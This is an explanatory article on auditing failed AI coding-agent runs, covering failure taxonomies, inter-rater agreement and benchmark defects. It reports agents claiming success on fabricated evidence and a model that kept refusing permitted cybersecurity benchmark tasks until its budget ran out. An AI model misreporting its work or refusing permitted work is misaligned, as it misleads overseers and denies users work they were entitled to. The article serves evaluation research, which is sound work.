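In one example of an unchecked assumption, Gemini has to create a shared directory. It tries to use `sudo`, which runs commands with administrator rights, and gets the error "sudo: not found". The agent concludes that it lacks the rights, but the error means only that `sudo` is missing. Its next command creates the directory without `sudo`, then uses `sudo` to add a group of users. The shell runs the second part only if the first succeeds, so when the same error appears again, it is evidence that the directory now exists. The agent instead concludes that it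 was denied permission again and builds everything in the wrong place.

A reader could also blame this failure on not knowing about `sudo`. The finding that agents misuse information more often than they lack knowledge or skill depends on many such judgments, though the readers' agreement on causes was fairly high, at 0.83.

Only 18% of the failed runs ended soon after the point of no observed recovery. In 28%, the agent mostly ran checks that could no longer change the outcome. In 24%, it kept repairing the wrong problem, which accounted for 39% of the steps wasted after that point. In 15%, it mostly repeated the same approach, and in the remaining 15%, it mostly claimed success on fabricated evidence. Fabrication appeared somewhere in 26% of the failures, usually at or after the point of no observed recovery, so an agent's closing summary is an unreliable account of what went wrong.

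In 71% of successful runs, the agent made at least one error and recovered from it. These recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts. The researchers also report that agents responded to an error signal in 92% of successful runs, but in only 37% of failed runs before the point of no observed recovery. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because successful runs never reach that point, so the agent has longer to respond.

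Pass rates ranged from 19% for Gemini in MiniSWE to 45% for GPT-5 in OpenHands. The scaffold made a large difference to some models, and Gemini's pass rate was 40% in Terminus2. Epistemic errors were the largest group in all 21 combinations, accounting for 44% to 80% of failures. Each combination contributed only about 56 failures, so each share has a margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points, and some of the variation between combinations is chance.

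The researchers began collecting these runs in May 2025, and several of the developers have since released much stronger models. The medians exclude the 1,197 aborted runs and may not hold for newer agents, which can work for far longer.

### Marking the points in a Django run

The SWE-bench task django-15863 concerns a bug in Django, a Python framework for websites. Zíma reported in *Filter floatformat drops precision in decimal numbers* that the function for displaying numbers turned 42.12345678901234567890 into 42.12345678901234400000. The code converted exact decimals to floating-point numbers, which keep only about 16 significant digits, and the fix takes one line.

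*Beyond Resolution Rates* compares two runs at this task, both in the SWE-agent scaffold. Claude 4 Sonnet passed after 37 actions. It read the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit and tested it several times. GPT-4, a much older model, failed after 36 actions. It found the right file, but 28 of its edits caused syntax errors, and it never ran the project's tests.

The published description doesn't number GPT-4's steps, but the counts narrow down where the three points lie. If 28 of 36 actions produced a syntax error, only eight did not, so the first visible sign came no later than action 9.

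The decisive error is harder to locate here. The point where the agent began to follow each broken edit with another of the same kind is a better candidate than the first broken edit, because at that first edit the agent still had many actions left and one clean edit could have repaired the damage. The point of no observed recovery would come when the repetition began or soon afterward. Errors appeared early in this run and the agent failed to use them, whereas in the website run it saw no sign of trouble until late.

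GPT-4 had earlier started editing without first reproducing the bug. This looks more like a contributing step than the decisive error, because reproducing the bug would not obviously have prevented the syntax errors. Another reader might disagree, and a replay in which the agent reproduces the bug first and then continues on its own could settle the question.

### What a reader can miss

Early mistakes are easier to see once you know that a run failed. Zhao and colleagues tested this by showing Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the beginnings of 600 runs, half of them failures, without the outcomes, and asking whether each run had already passed the point of no observed recovery. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it missed most of the runs that had passed that point. It caught 18.2% of them when given only the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the main requirements. A human expert might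 do better, but a reader should still judge each suspected error only by what the transcript had revealed up to that step.

Readers also need to understand the code. On some high-resolution screens, the plotting library matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution setting, and a bug caused the setting to double again each time a user saved and reloaded the figure. The best of the 19 agents in *Beyond Resolution Rates* found the right file but tried to stop the doubling by editing four display files. The reference patch keeps the doubling and restores the original value before saving. A reader who didn't know the doubling was intentional might follow all 61 steps of the run and find the agent's plan sensible.

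Long transcripts make this harder. The coding runs that Wang, Xie and Huo studied averaged 52 steps and nearly 290,000 characters, or roughly a hundred pages, and about three quarters of that was tool output. Wang, Wen and colleagues excluded transcripts over 200,000 characters because they thought nobody could read one that long in one pass. That limit would exclude an average-length coding run from the other study. Skimming for error messages saves time, but it would miss the decisive step of the website run because that step produced no output.

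A transcript may omit some of the agent's reasoning, because many transcripts contain only what the model or scaffold logged, and some model providers return only a summary of the reasoning or none of it. The reader can then see that an agent edited the wrong file, but has to guess whether it misread the code or never understood it. Zhao and colleagues' distinction between epistemic errors and gaps in competence depends on the missing reasoning.

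Even when a transcript includes the agent's reasoning, that reasoning may not be what drove the action. Naagarajan and Streif compared several ways of telling failed customer-service runs from successful ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A measure based on the model's internal activity scored 0.79, while one based on the transcript's text scored 0.55. The text measure was crude and the agents were not coding, so this does not show that the stated reasoning was false, but it suggests that a transcript can leave out signs of failure present inside the model. A reader can at least check what the agent wrote against what it did. If the agent writes that it has confirmed the fix but the preceding steps include no test, the note should record the missing test.

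## Turning notes into categories that two readers can apply

After reading 40 failed runs, an auditor has 40 free-form notes. To count the causes of failure, the auditor has to group the notes into categories, and the counts mean little unless a second reader would sort the same transcripts in much the same way. The usual procedure comes from qualitative research, where social scientists have the same problem with interviews.

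### From free notes to fixed definitions

In the first stage, called open coding, the reader describes each failure without a prepared list of categories. For the invented invoice program, two notes might be "changed the date display, though the conversion code was open at step 3" and "kept calling the editor after 'command not found'". The reader then groups notes that describe the same problem and names each group. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests five to ten groups, chosen so that each needs a different kind of investigation. For example, the investigator checks what the agent understood before it acted if the failure was in planning, and whether the agent turned a sound plan into the right commands if the failure was in execution.

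Each group then needs a written definition that settles borderline cases. A definition of "wrong diagnosis" might require that the agent saw the faulty code and acted on a mistaken explanation of the bug. If it never opened that code, the run belongs under "stopped searching too soon". Dubois and colleagues recommend including examples that match the definition and some that don't.

The reader keeps going through new transcripts until no new categories emerge, a point known as saturation. The reader then freezes the definitions and relabels every transcript, because the first notes were written before the later categories existed. Applying a fixed list of categories is called closed coding.

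An auditor who declares saturation after ten transcripts without a new category has probably found the common causes of failure but may be missing several rarer ones. Ten random transcripts of failed runs have a 60% chance of missing a failure mode that occurs in 5% of failures.

Saturation on one kind of task is also weak evidence of saturation on another. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, describe AdaMAST, a program that builds a list of failure modes from an agent's transcripts. They ran it on six domains and, for each pair of lists, divided the number of categories the two shared by the number that appeared in either. The average was 0.14. It rose to 0.50 when they mapped the categories onto broad families, so much of the difference is in the specific categories within those families.

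A homemade list of categories can have gaps even in familiar areas. The early taxonomy in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* left out the failure modes that dominated the project's transcripts, although published taxonomies covered related ones. A new list is worth checking against published ones before it is frozen.

### The nine categories of AgentRx

AgentRx, first published in February 2026, combines a tool for diagnosing failed runs with a benchmark that now has 170 of them. The runs cover 11 task settings, including customer service, cloud incidents and open-ended work with websites and files. The researchers developed categories from transcripts, and three annotators used them to label the runs. The researchers froze the definitions before the annotators labeled the last domain, so labeling it tested whether the categories fit runs that had not been used to develop them.

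| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction or plan adherence failure | Skipping or adding steps despite having the necessary information | Leaving the required fix out of an incident report |
| Invention of new information | Relying on something with no basis in the evidence | Making up a web link |
| Invalid invocation | A malformed tool call | Modifying an order without naming the replacement item |
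| Misinterpretation of tool output | Misreading a result, or using only part of it | Miscounting the available T-shirts |
| Intent–plan misalignment | Misunderstanding the goal or a constraint | Canceling a whole order to remove a garden hose |
| Underspecified user intent | Missing information that the task requires | Not knowing which black lamp the customer wants |
| Intent not supported | No tool for the requested action | Being asked for a snapshot from a video |
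| Guardrails triggered | A safety policy or website blocks a sound plan | Meeting a CAPTCHA |
| System failure | A connection problem | Being unable to reach a database |

A tenth label, "inconclusive", is for runs that fit none of these, and whoever uses it has to propose a category name.

AgentRx's annotators listed the failures in each run and then chose the earliest one from which the agents never recovered. In one run, a team of agents had to find and read a research paper. The web-browsing agent could not get the documents, and an earlier dataset lists this, at step 3, as the cause of the whole failure. But the coordinating agent recovered by passing the job to a file-reading agent. At step 33 that agent tried to open a file at a path that did not exist, and the team made no further progress. AgentRx therefore labels the run "invention of new information". An auditor who labeled the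 first failure would have attributed the run to poor web access.

AgentRx provides yes-or-no questions to separate similar categories. A reader considering "invalid invocation" checks that the tool reported an error in the request itself and that the main problem was not the network. The categories are still hard to apply automatically. AgentRx's language-model reader, which also received a list of rule violations found in the transcript, chose the same category as the annotators in 46% to 66% of runs and the same step in 36% to 83%, depending on the domain. On customer-service runs, a version that did not receive the list used "plan adherence" as a catch-all. It labeled 75% of the true adherence failures correctly but never recognized a system failure or an invented fact.

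### Measuring agreement between readers

Suppose two readers of the invented audit independently sort the 40 transcripts into "wrong diagnosis" and "other", using a loose first definition.

| | Reader B: wrong diagnosis | Reader B: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A: wrong diagnosis | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Reader A: other | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 40 |

The two readers gave the same label to 32 of 40 transcripts, so their observed agreement is 80%. Both would report that wrong diagnosis caused 50% of the failures, which hides their disagreement about the other eight transcripts.

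Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Each reader chose "wrong diagnosis" half the time, so if they had assigned their labels at random, both would have chosen it for 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the transcripts. They would both have chosen "other" for another 25%, which makes the chance agreement 50%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the readers covered:

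κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

With only 40 transcripts, the estimate has a 95% interval from about 0.35 to 0.85. For comparison, AdaMAST accepts a new taxonomy only when its language-model readers reach 0.75.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when a category is rare. Suppose two readers sort 40 transcripts into "wrong diagnosis" and "other". They agree that 2 are "wrong diagnosis" and 30 are "other", and they disagree on the remaining 8, with each reader marking a different 4 as "wrong diagnosis". They agree on 80% of the transcripts, but because each uses "other" for 34 of the 40, chance agreement is 74.5% and kappa is only 0.22.

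Raw agreement percentages are hard to compare because the agreement expected by chance differs between labeling tasks. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure modes for teams of agents. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of agents that consult stronger models, cites MAST's validation, in which a language model matched experts' labels with 94% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77. If both figures describe the same labels, chance alone would have produced about 74% agreement, presumably because most failure modes are absent from most transcripts. For *Ask Your Advisor* itself, people checked a language model's choice of the main failure mode in 40 runs and agreed with 87.5% of the choices. Chance agreement is usually much lower when readers choose one label from 14, so the 87.5% could reflect stronger agreement than the 94%.

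### What discussion repairs

The two readers compare notes on the eight disputed transcripts. In all eight, the agent never opened the file containing the bug. Each reader had called this a wrong diagnosis four times and "other" four times, so neither had been able to apply the definition consistently. They add a rule that a failure counts as a wrong diagnosis only if the agent saw the faulty code, and they create a new category, "stopped searching too soon". When they relabel all 40 transcripts, the rule also moves four that they had agreed on out of "wrong diagnosis". That category falls from 50% of the failures to 30%, although the runs are the same.

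Discussion helps readers find gaps in a definition and evidence that one of them overlooked. But their near-perfect agreement on these 40 transcripts no longer tests the definitions, because they settled the labels together and one may have deferred to a more confident colleague. The report should give their agreement from before the discussion. The revised definitions still need a test on transcripts that neither reader has seen, preferably with a third reader who didn't help write the definitions.

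Cemri and colleagues did something close to this for MAST. Their readers reached a kappa of 0.88 over three rounds of labeling and discussion, then 0.79 on agent systems that had not contributed to the taxonomy. The second figure is the better guide to what a new user can expect. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of research agents, reports 0.85 for three experts in the last of five rounds. That shows how closely trained readers can agree, but not how clear the definitions are to a newcomer. Agreement can also stay low among experts. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts judged whether teams of agents had grounded their claims, and they scored 0.40 on a version of kappa for more than two readers.

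Two readers can also agree on a category and both be wrong, as when both mistake an intentional feature of the code for a bug. In their AdaMAST study, Cemri and colleagues say that agreement shows only that readers can apply a taxonomy consistently, so they also compared labels from a panel of language models with those of human experts on 117 transcripts. The panel's kappa with the experts was 0.52 using a handmade list of 20 categories and 0.68 using AdaMAST's list. The models and prompts were the same, so the difference came from the list alone.

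### Five headlines from the same 40 failures

After relabeling, the invented audit has 12 wrong diagnoses, 12 runs that stopped searching too soon, 6 missed requirements, 4 missing programs and 6 unclear cases. The readers also noted that in 26 runs the agent ended by reporting success on a faulty change, and that in 28 it never ran the project's tests. All of the following headlines would be accurate.

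| Choice of category | Headline |
|---|---|
| One cause per run, fine categories | Wrong diagnosis and stopping the search too soon each cause 30% of failures |
| One cause per run, coarse categories | The agent fails to understand the bug in 60% of failures |
| The same, leaving out unclear runs | The agent fails to understand the bug in 71% of failures |
| Symptom at the end of the run | The agent wrongly reports success in 65% of failures |
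| Every problem present in the run | The agent skips the project's tests in 70% of failures |

A developer who reads the first headline might work on how the agent searches code, while one who reads the last might require the agent to run tests. The tests would catch some faulty changes, but an agent that has misunderstood the bug may still be unable to fix them.

Counting every error instead of counting each run once can change how failure categories rank. In one AgentRx run, a web-browsing agent failed ten times to find the arrival times for a particular date, and the coordinating agent then tried twelve times to get them by email or phone. The annotators labeled the first ten errors as plan adherence failures and the other twelve as intent–plan misalignment. Misalignment is therefore the most frequent error in the run, but the root cause of the run's failure is the first failed search.

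When readers can give a run several labels, a category's percentage depends on whether it is a share of runs or a share of labels. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) applied MAST to conversations between agents and found system-design failures in 88.2% of them, coordination failures in 67.8% and verification failures in 58.8%. These add up to 215% because most conversations had more than one kind of failure. Divided by that total, the figures would be 41%, 32% and 27%. *UniACE* (2026), an evaluation framework for agents, reports failures as shares of the labels assigned, so a model's share for one category can fall just because its runs received more labels of other kinds.

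Giving each run one label makes the totals easy to understand but forces a choice between causes that worked together. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for this reason. *Ask Your Advisor* records one main failure mode for each run and lists any others present. In a small manual audit, this takes little extra work and lets the auditor both count the main failure modes and see which ones occurred together.

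The auditor should start with fine categories, because merging them later takes minutes, while splitting a coarse one means rereading the transcripts. Dubois and colleagues' study of refusals distinguished agents that refused throughout from agents that hesitated but then made real progress. With a single yes-or-no label, they would have had to decide in advance whether hesitation counts as refusal. However, readers agree less often on fine distinctions. AdaMAST's threshold of 0.75 applies to broad areas of failure, so agreement on individual categories may be lower.

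With an "unclear" label, readers don't have to guess when the transcript doesn't show why a run failed. It should be separate from "other", which is for a cause that is clear but has no category yet. Many "other" labels suggest that the list needs more categories. If many runs are "unclear", the transcripts may be missing information, or the readers may need to know the code better. Leaving the unclear runs out of the percentages is safe only if they failed for similar reasons to the rest, which is doubtful if the hardest bugs are also the hardest to diagnose.

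### AgentRx and MAST on one failed run

MAST divides its 14 failure modes into three groups. System-design failures include disobeying the task specification and repeating steps. Inter-agent failures include withholding information and ignoring another agent's input. Verification failures include stopping too early and checking the work badly or not at all.

In the Terminal-Bench website run described earlier, GPT-5 took a command's empty output at step 2 to mean it had reached the project's repository, and wrote all the pages in the wrong directory. The two sets of definitions lead to different accounts of this run.

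| | AgentRx | MAST |
|---|---|---|
| What the reader labels | The earliest failure without recovery | Every failure mode present |
| Website run | Misinterpretation of tool output | No or incomplete verification; disobeyed task specification |
| Where the label points | How the agent reads results | How the agent checks its work |

Even within AgentRx, a second reader could reasonably choose "invention of new information", because an empty output neither confirms nor contradicts the agent's belief that it had moved. The MAST labels are easier to agree on here, but they don't show that the run went wrong at step 2.

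The taxonomies also differ on the second invoice run, in which the agent keeps calling a broken editing tool. MAST has a natural label for the agent's behavior, "step repetition", but none for the broken tool. AgentRx has no category for repetition, and a reader using it must choose between "system failure", which the definition limits to connection problems, and "intent not supported", which is for actions that no tool can perform. Neither fits well, but both attribute the failure to something outside the agent.

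### Why the percentages cannot be set side by side

Readers can count only the kinds of failure that their taxonomy includes. Four AgentRx categories, including system failures and malformed tool calls, have no counterpart in MAST, so a MAST chart would show no system failures even if they were common. The AgentRx paper reports that its tool assigned one of these four labels to 7.6% of 1,022 transcripts from the MAST collection. This figure only roughly measures the gap, because the tool often chose the wrong category on AgentRx's own benchmark and the MAST transcripts have no root-cause labels to check it against.

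Categories with similar names can also divide the same behavior differently. Zhao and colleagues found that most of their Terminal-Bench failures began with an agent misusing or ignoring available information. *CLI-Universe* (2026), which also assigns one main cause to each failed Terminal-Bench run, found that frontier models fail mostly at verification. An agent that acts on an unchecked assumption fits both descriptions, and the studies used different models and different versions of the benchmark. Readers therefore can't tell from the percentages how much of the contrast comes from the agents, or conclude that newer models handle information better and check their work worse.

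Using the same taxonomy does not guarantee a fair comparison either. *AgentAtlas* (2026) adopts AgentRx's nine categories with what it calls minor changes in terminology, but its list includes "recovery failure". AgentRx has no such category and uses failure to recover to help decide which error to label. *Ask Your Advisor* uses MAST but leaves out runs without a usable transcript, including some Terminal-Bench crashes, so its denominator would differ from that of a MAST study that counted such runs.

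A fair comparison of two studies requires the same readers to label both sets of transcripts with the same definitions. If that is too much work, they can label a random sample from each study with both taxonomies and count how often each category in one applies to the same transcript as each category in the other. This is possible only if researchers publish their transcripts, their definitions and the label for each run.

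## Separating the agent's errors from defects in the task and the setup

Two of the categories in the invented audit, "missed requirements" and "missing programs", don't show whether the agent or the task was at fault. An agent can miss a requirement because it read carelessly or because nobody wrote the requirement down. A task defect is a fault in the instructions, tests or environment that can make a correct solution fail or an incorrect one pass.

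### Four questions for each failed run

| Question | How to check | What a "no" points to |
|---|---|---|
| Did the instructions determine what the tests require? | Look for each failed check in the instruction and the code the agent could read | A missing or contradictory requirement |
| Did the environment work? | Run the reference patch in the same container and look for errors the agent could not have caused | A missing program, a dead web link, too little memory |
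| Did the grader judge the result correctly? | Compare what the submitted code does with what the instruction asked for | A valid result that the grader rejected |
| Did the agent try? | Look at what it spent its steps on | A refusal, or an agent that gave up early |

If the reference patch fails the tests in the container, the task or the setup is broken. The task may still be unfair if the patch passes, because the same person often wrote both the patch and the tests.

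Before blaming a failure on a fault in the task or setup, the reader has to ask whether the run would have passed without that fault. Suppose an agent on the invoice task fails the unfair test for the unstated error message and also gets the dates wrong for New York. The run would score zero even if that test were fair, so the note should record both problems and give the wrong dates as the cause. If only the tests are at fault, regrading the saved code will show whether the run would have passed. Otherwise somebody has to run the agent again, preferably several times, because a single pass could be luck.

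Suppose the readers of the invented audit ask these questions about their 40 failures. The four runs with missing programs failed because of faults in the setup. In four of the six runs with missed requirements, the requirement appears only in the hidden tests, and the code is otherwise sound. Defects therefore caused 8 of the 40 failures, or 20%, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 35%. Wrong diagnosis accounts for 12 of all 40 failures (30%) and 12 of the 32 that were the agent's own (38%). A report should give both figures, since a developer who wants to improve the agent needs the second.

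### Requirements the agent could not have known

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. The issue asks for type hints to appear in the diagrams that pylint draws. The human who fixed it put part of the solution in a new function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name but the issue never mentions. An agent that solves the problem without creating a function of that name gets an import error before any test checks a diagram.

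In a task from sympy, a mathematics library, the original code change fixed three problems with one function, but the instruction describes only one. The tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the problem described but failed the tests for the other two.

Instructions can also mislead the agent. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, describes a task about turning entries in a table of contents into text. The examples in the instruction have one space before the first vertical bar, but the hidden tests require two, so an agent that copies the examples exactly will fail.

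These cases are fairly clear, but it is harder to judge a requirement that nobody stated and that a good engineer might infer. OpenAI calls an instruction underspecified only if the missing requirement can't reasonably be inferred, and a reviewer often has to study the surrounding code to decide that. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) found an issue that reports a failure with negative hours, while the tests also check negative minutes. They labeled the task defective because they wanted an upper limit on the number of defects. The opposite judgment is easy to defend, since few maintainers would accept a fix that left negative minutes broken.

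Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends that two experts in the field should independently reach the same verdict on whether a solution passes. If two readers disagree about the negative minutes, their disagreement is evidence of a problem with the task.

When the instruction and the tests disagree, either can be changed. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how the maintainers of Terminal-Bench repaired version 2.0. The Chinese company Z.ai had earlier repaired tasks by changing the instructions to state what the tests check. The maintainers more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution, because stating what the tests check gives away part of the answer.

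### Valid results that the grader rejects

A grader can reject a correct answer even when the instructions are clear. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. Anthropic reports that a researcher then found several faults, including ambiguous instructions, tasks with randomness that made exact reproduction impossible, and a grader that rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After the repairs, and with a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%. Anthropic does not report how much of the 53-point gain came from fixing the grader.

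Task defects can also favor the wrong model. METR found tasks in its benchmark where agents were told to reach a stated score but had to exceed it to pass. Claude models followed the instruction and failed, while models that ignored the stated target did better.

### Broken tools and tight limits

A task can work on one company's computers and fail on another's. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because they do not run reliably on its infrastructure. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, typical causes are tests that need network access and software versions that clash. Yet agents solved 11 of those 16 tasks at least once in another group's runs. The auditor therefore has to check the environment where the failed runs took place and can't rely on another group's list of broken tasks.

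When a transcript shows a crash caused by the environment, the agent might have failed the task even without it. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six settings for memory and processing power. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under strict limits to 2.1% when containers could use three times the specified resources, but the score barely changed because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. With no limits, errors fell to 0.5% and the score was 6 percentage points higher than under strict limits. At that point, the extra memory also let the agent use approaches that had been impossible under tighter limits.

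One of the tasks involves fitting a statistical model. Some agents begin by installing a large set of data-science packages and, under tight memory limits, run out before they write any code for the solution. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. When Buchanan and colleagues repaired a resource limit, they set it to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the grader needed. If a container offers less than that, it seems reasonable to blame the setup for the first kind of failure. Otherwise, the agent chose an approach that needed too much memory.

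Time limits raise the same problem on a larger scale. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, more than half of the failed runs ended because time ran out. The share was 68% in Anthropic's scaffold, Claude Code, and 18% in Google's Gemini CLI, though the two scaffolds ran different models. Buchanan and colleagues then gave some agents up to 32 times as long. At the normal limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex scaffold than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own scaffold, and the extra time closed most of that gap. Many of the failures in Terminus-2 therefore happened because the agent worked too slowly. A reader should label them "ran out of time" and add what the agent was doing when it stopped, because an agent two steps from a correct fix needs a different remedy from one that is repeating itself.

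### Refusals and other runs without a real attempt

The UK AI Security Institute examined 6,390 transcripts from nine models, each of which attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times. Its researchers first read a selection of failed runs from ten tasks and noticed that one model, which they call B4, tended to refuse. They then searched the whole set for refusals.

About 30% of the transcripts from the model B4 were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 typically submitted these refusals as answers. A wrong answer didn't end the run, so B4 could keep refusing until the budget ran out. Across 710 attempts, it called the submission tool about 60,000 times. In the results, these runs look like ordinary failures, and someone judging by length alone might think the model kept trying to solve the task.

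Other models worked for a while and then stopped calling tools. Instead, they declared the task impossible, asked the user for help or summarized their progress. These cases are harder to classify because the scaffold may be partly responsible. Three of the models failed to call a tool in more than a quarter of their messages. The institute thinks different prompts might have helped, but it did not test this. It also says that B4 might have achieved a much higher pass rate without the refusals.

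Hacking puzzles probably cause more refusals than ordinary bug fixes, and these models date from February 2024 to May 2025. But refusals still occur in coding benchmarks, and Terminal-Bench dropped two tasks from version 4.0 because of them.

Refusals need their own category. Someone testing whether a model can do the work should treat a refused run as missing data, but a customer who wants the work done has good reason to count it as a failure.

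### Three audits of SWE-bench tasks

Researchers have applied questions like these to whole benchmarks, though each team chose which tasks to read in a different way.

| Audit | Tasks reviewed | How the team chose them | Defective tasks | Share of those reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain, SWE-bench Verified | 40 | From 85 that five leading systems all failed | 14 | 35% |
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Verified | 138 | OpenAI's o3 did not solve them consistently | 82 | 59% |
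| OpenAI, SWE-Bench Pro, agents and a researcher | 286 | An automated filter flagged them | 200 | 70% |
| OpenAI, SWE-Bench Pro, engineers | 286 | The same filter | 249 | 87% |

OpenAI audited the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required unstated implementation details. In 18.8%, they checked functionality that the description left out, and 5.1% had other faults.

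The 59.4% is a share of the tasks that gave o3 trouble, not of the whole benchmark. The 82 defective tasks make up 16.4% of all 500, which is a minimum because the audit did not cover the other 362.

Eight months earlier, Brand and Denain had estimated that only 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark is defective. They applied their defect rate of 35% to the tasks that none of the five systems solved, and then to those that only one or two solved. This assumes that tasks most systems solve are sound. Even if the 40 tasks were a random selection from the 85, the 95% interval around 35% would run from about 22% to 50%. The two audits still disagree, because Brand and Denain meant their strict reading to give an upper limit, and that limit is below OpenAI's minimum. OpenAI may have counted more kinds of problems as defects, or found more defects because it used more reviewers.

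OpenAI responded to its own audit by recommending SWE-Bench Pro instead. In July 2026 it published an audit of that benchmark too. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways.

In the first, investigator agents based on Codex examined each task several times. With access to the code and the environment, they could run tests and investigate common model failures. A researcher read their summaries, made the final decision, and judged 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, to be broken.

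In the second, five experienced engineers reviewed each task. They judged it from the instruction, the tests and the reference patch before looking at the filter's analysis or any transcript, and they sent disagreements for further review. They identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

Both groups sorted the problems into overly strict tests, underspecified instructions, misleading instructions and tests that check too little. The engineers' judgments overlapped with the categories from the agent-assisted review in 74% of cases. OpenAI does not correct this figure for chance, and the engineers often chose several labels for one task, which makes overlap more likely. The two groups differed most over tests that check too little, which let incomplete work pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. OpenAI concluded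 that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdrew its recommendation.

The engineers and investigator agents read only flagged tasks, not a random sample, so the number of defects in the other 445 is unknown. If 10% of those were also broken, the engineers' total would rise from 34% to about 40%. The 34% may also be too high, because reviewers who know that a filter has flagged every task may be quicker to find fault. OpenAI could have checked for both errors by including some unflagged tasks in the review. If the engineers had found nothing wrong with 60 tasks drawn at random from the 445, they could have ruled out a defect rate above about 5%, or about 22 further tasks.

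### What changed when the maintainers repaired Terminal-Bench

An audit of tasks shows how many are defective, but not how many failures the defects caused. Measuring that requires repairing the tasks and running the agents again, which Buchanan and colleagues did with 19 agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1. Of the 28 repaired tasks, 16 had tests that didn't match the instruction, 12 depended on something external, such as a software package or a website, that had changed since the benchmark's release, and 8 had problems with the environment or its resource limits. Some tasks had more than one kind of defect.

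| Task | Pass rate before | Pass rate after | What the maintainers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | 5% | 80% | Tests |
| caffe-cifar-10 | 5% | 69% | Instruction, environment, tests and resource limits |
| torch-tensor-parallelism | 15% | 67% | Instruction and memory |
| sam-cell-seg | 0% | 53% | Instruction and tests |
| query-optimize | 50% | 43% | Instruction and time limit |
| overfull-hbox | 53% | 37% | Reference solution |

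The pass rate rose on 17 of the 28 tasks, fell on 10 and stayed the same on one. Some of the smaller changes are probably chance. The pass rate fell on overfull-hbox because a broken build in version 2.0 had let the grader accept wrong answers. The query-optimize tests had required agents to leave a database file unchanged, but the instruction hadn't mentioned this. The pass rate did not improve after the maintainers added the requirement to the instruction, perhaps because few agents had failed for that reason.

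Repairing the 28 defective tasks raised their average pass rate from 35% to 48%, and five of the tasks account for 63% of the total change. The share of runs that failed fell from 65% to 52%, a net reduction of about a fifth. Attributing every failure on these tasks to the benchmark would therefore overstate the defects' effect about fivefold. Even when a task is on a published list of broken ones, the reader of a failed run has to ask whether it would have passed without the defect.

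The ranking of the agents changed little, but individual scores moved by up to 12 percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code climbed three places. The two weakest agents, which had scored below 40%, scored slightly lower on the repaired version. Buchanan and colleagues point out that 19 of the 28 tasks are rated hard, and repairing a hard task makes little difference to an agent that would rarely solve it anyway.

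### Why defects crowd the failures of strong models

Suppose that a share d of a benchmark's tasks is defective and always fails, and that an agent solves a share s of the rest. The agent fails all the defective tasks and a share 1 − s of the sound ones, so its total failure rate is d + (1 − d)(1 − s). The share of its failures that come from defects is

d / (d + (1 − d)(1 − s))

On a benchmark of 100 tasks, 10 of them defective, an agent that solves half of the 90 sound tasks fails the other 45 and all 10 defective ones, so defects cause 10 of its 55 failures, or 18%. An agent that solves 95% of the sound tasks fails 4.5 of them on average, so defects cause 10 of its 14.5 failures, or 69%. The share is higher for the better agent because it fails fewer sound tasks, while the number of defective tasks stays the same.

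| Sound tasks solved | 5% of tasks defective | 10% defective | 30% defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 18% | 46% |
| 80% | 21% | 36% | 68% |
| 90% | 34% | 53% | 81% |
| 95% | 51% | 69% | 90% |
| 99% | 84% | 92% | 98% |

The formula depends on three assumptions that often fail in practice.

It assumes that no agent passes a defective task. If that were true, no agent could score above 1 − d, but the top score on SWE-Bench Pro was 80.3% when OpenAI judged at least 27.4% of its tasks broken. That agent failed about 144 of the 731 tasks. Even if all of those were broken, it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 broken tasks on the agent-assisted count, or 105 of the 249 on the engineers' count. Tests that check too little explain part of this, but the engineers named them as the main problem in only about 69 tasks. Agents can also guess or remember an unstated requirement. GPT-5.2 solved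 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the instruction did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it knew the parameter from a later version of the software.

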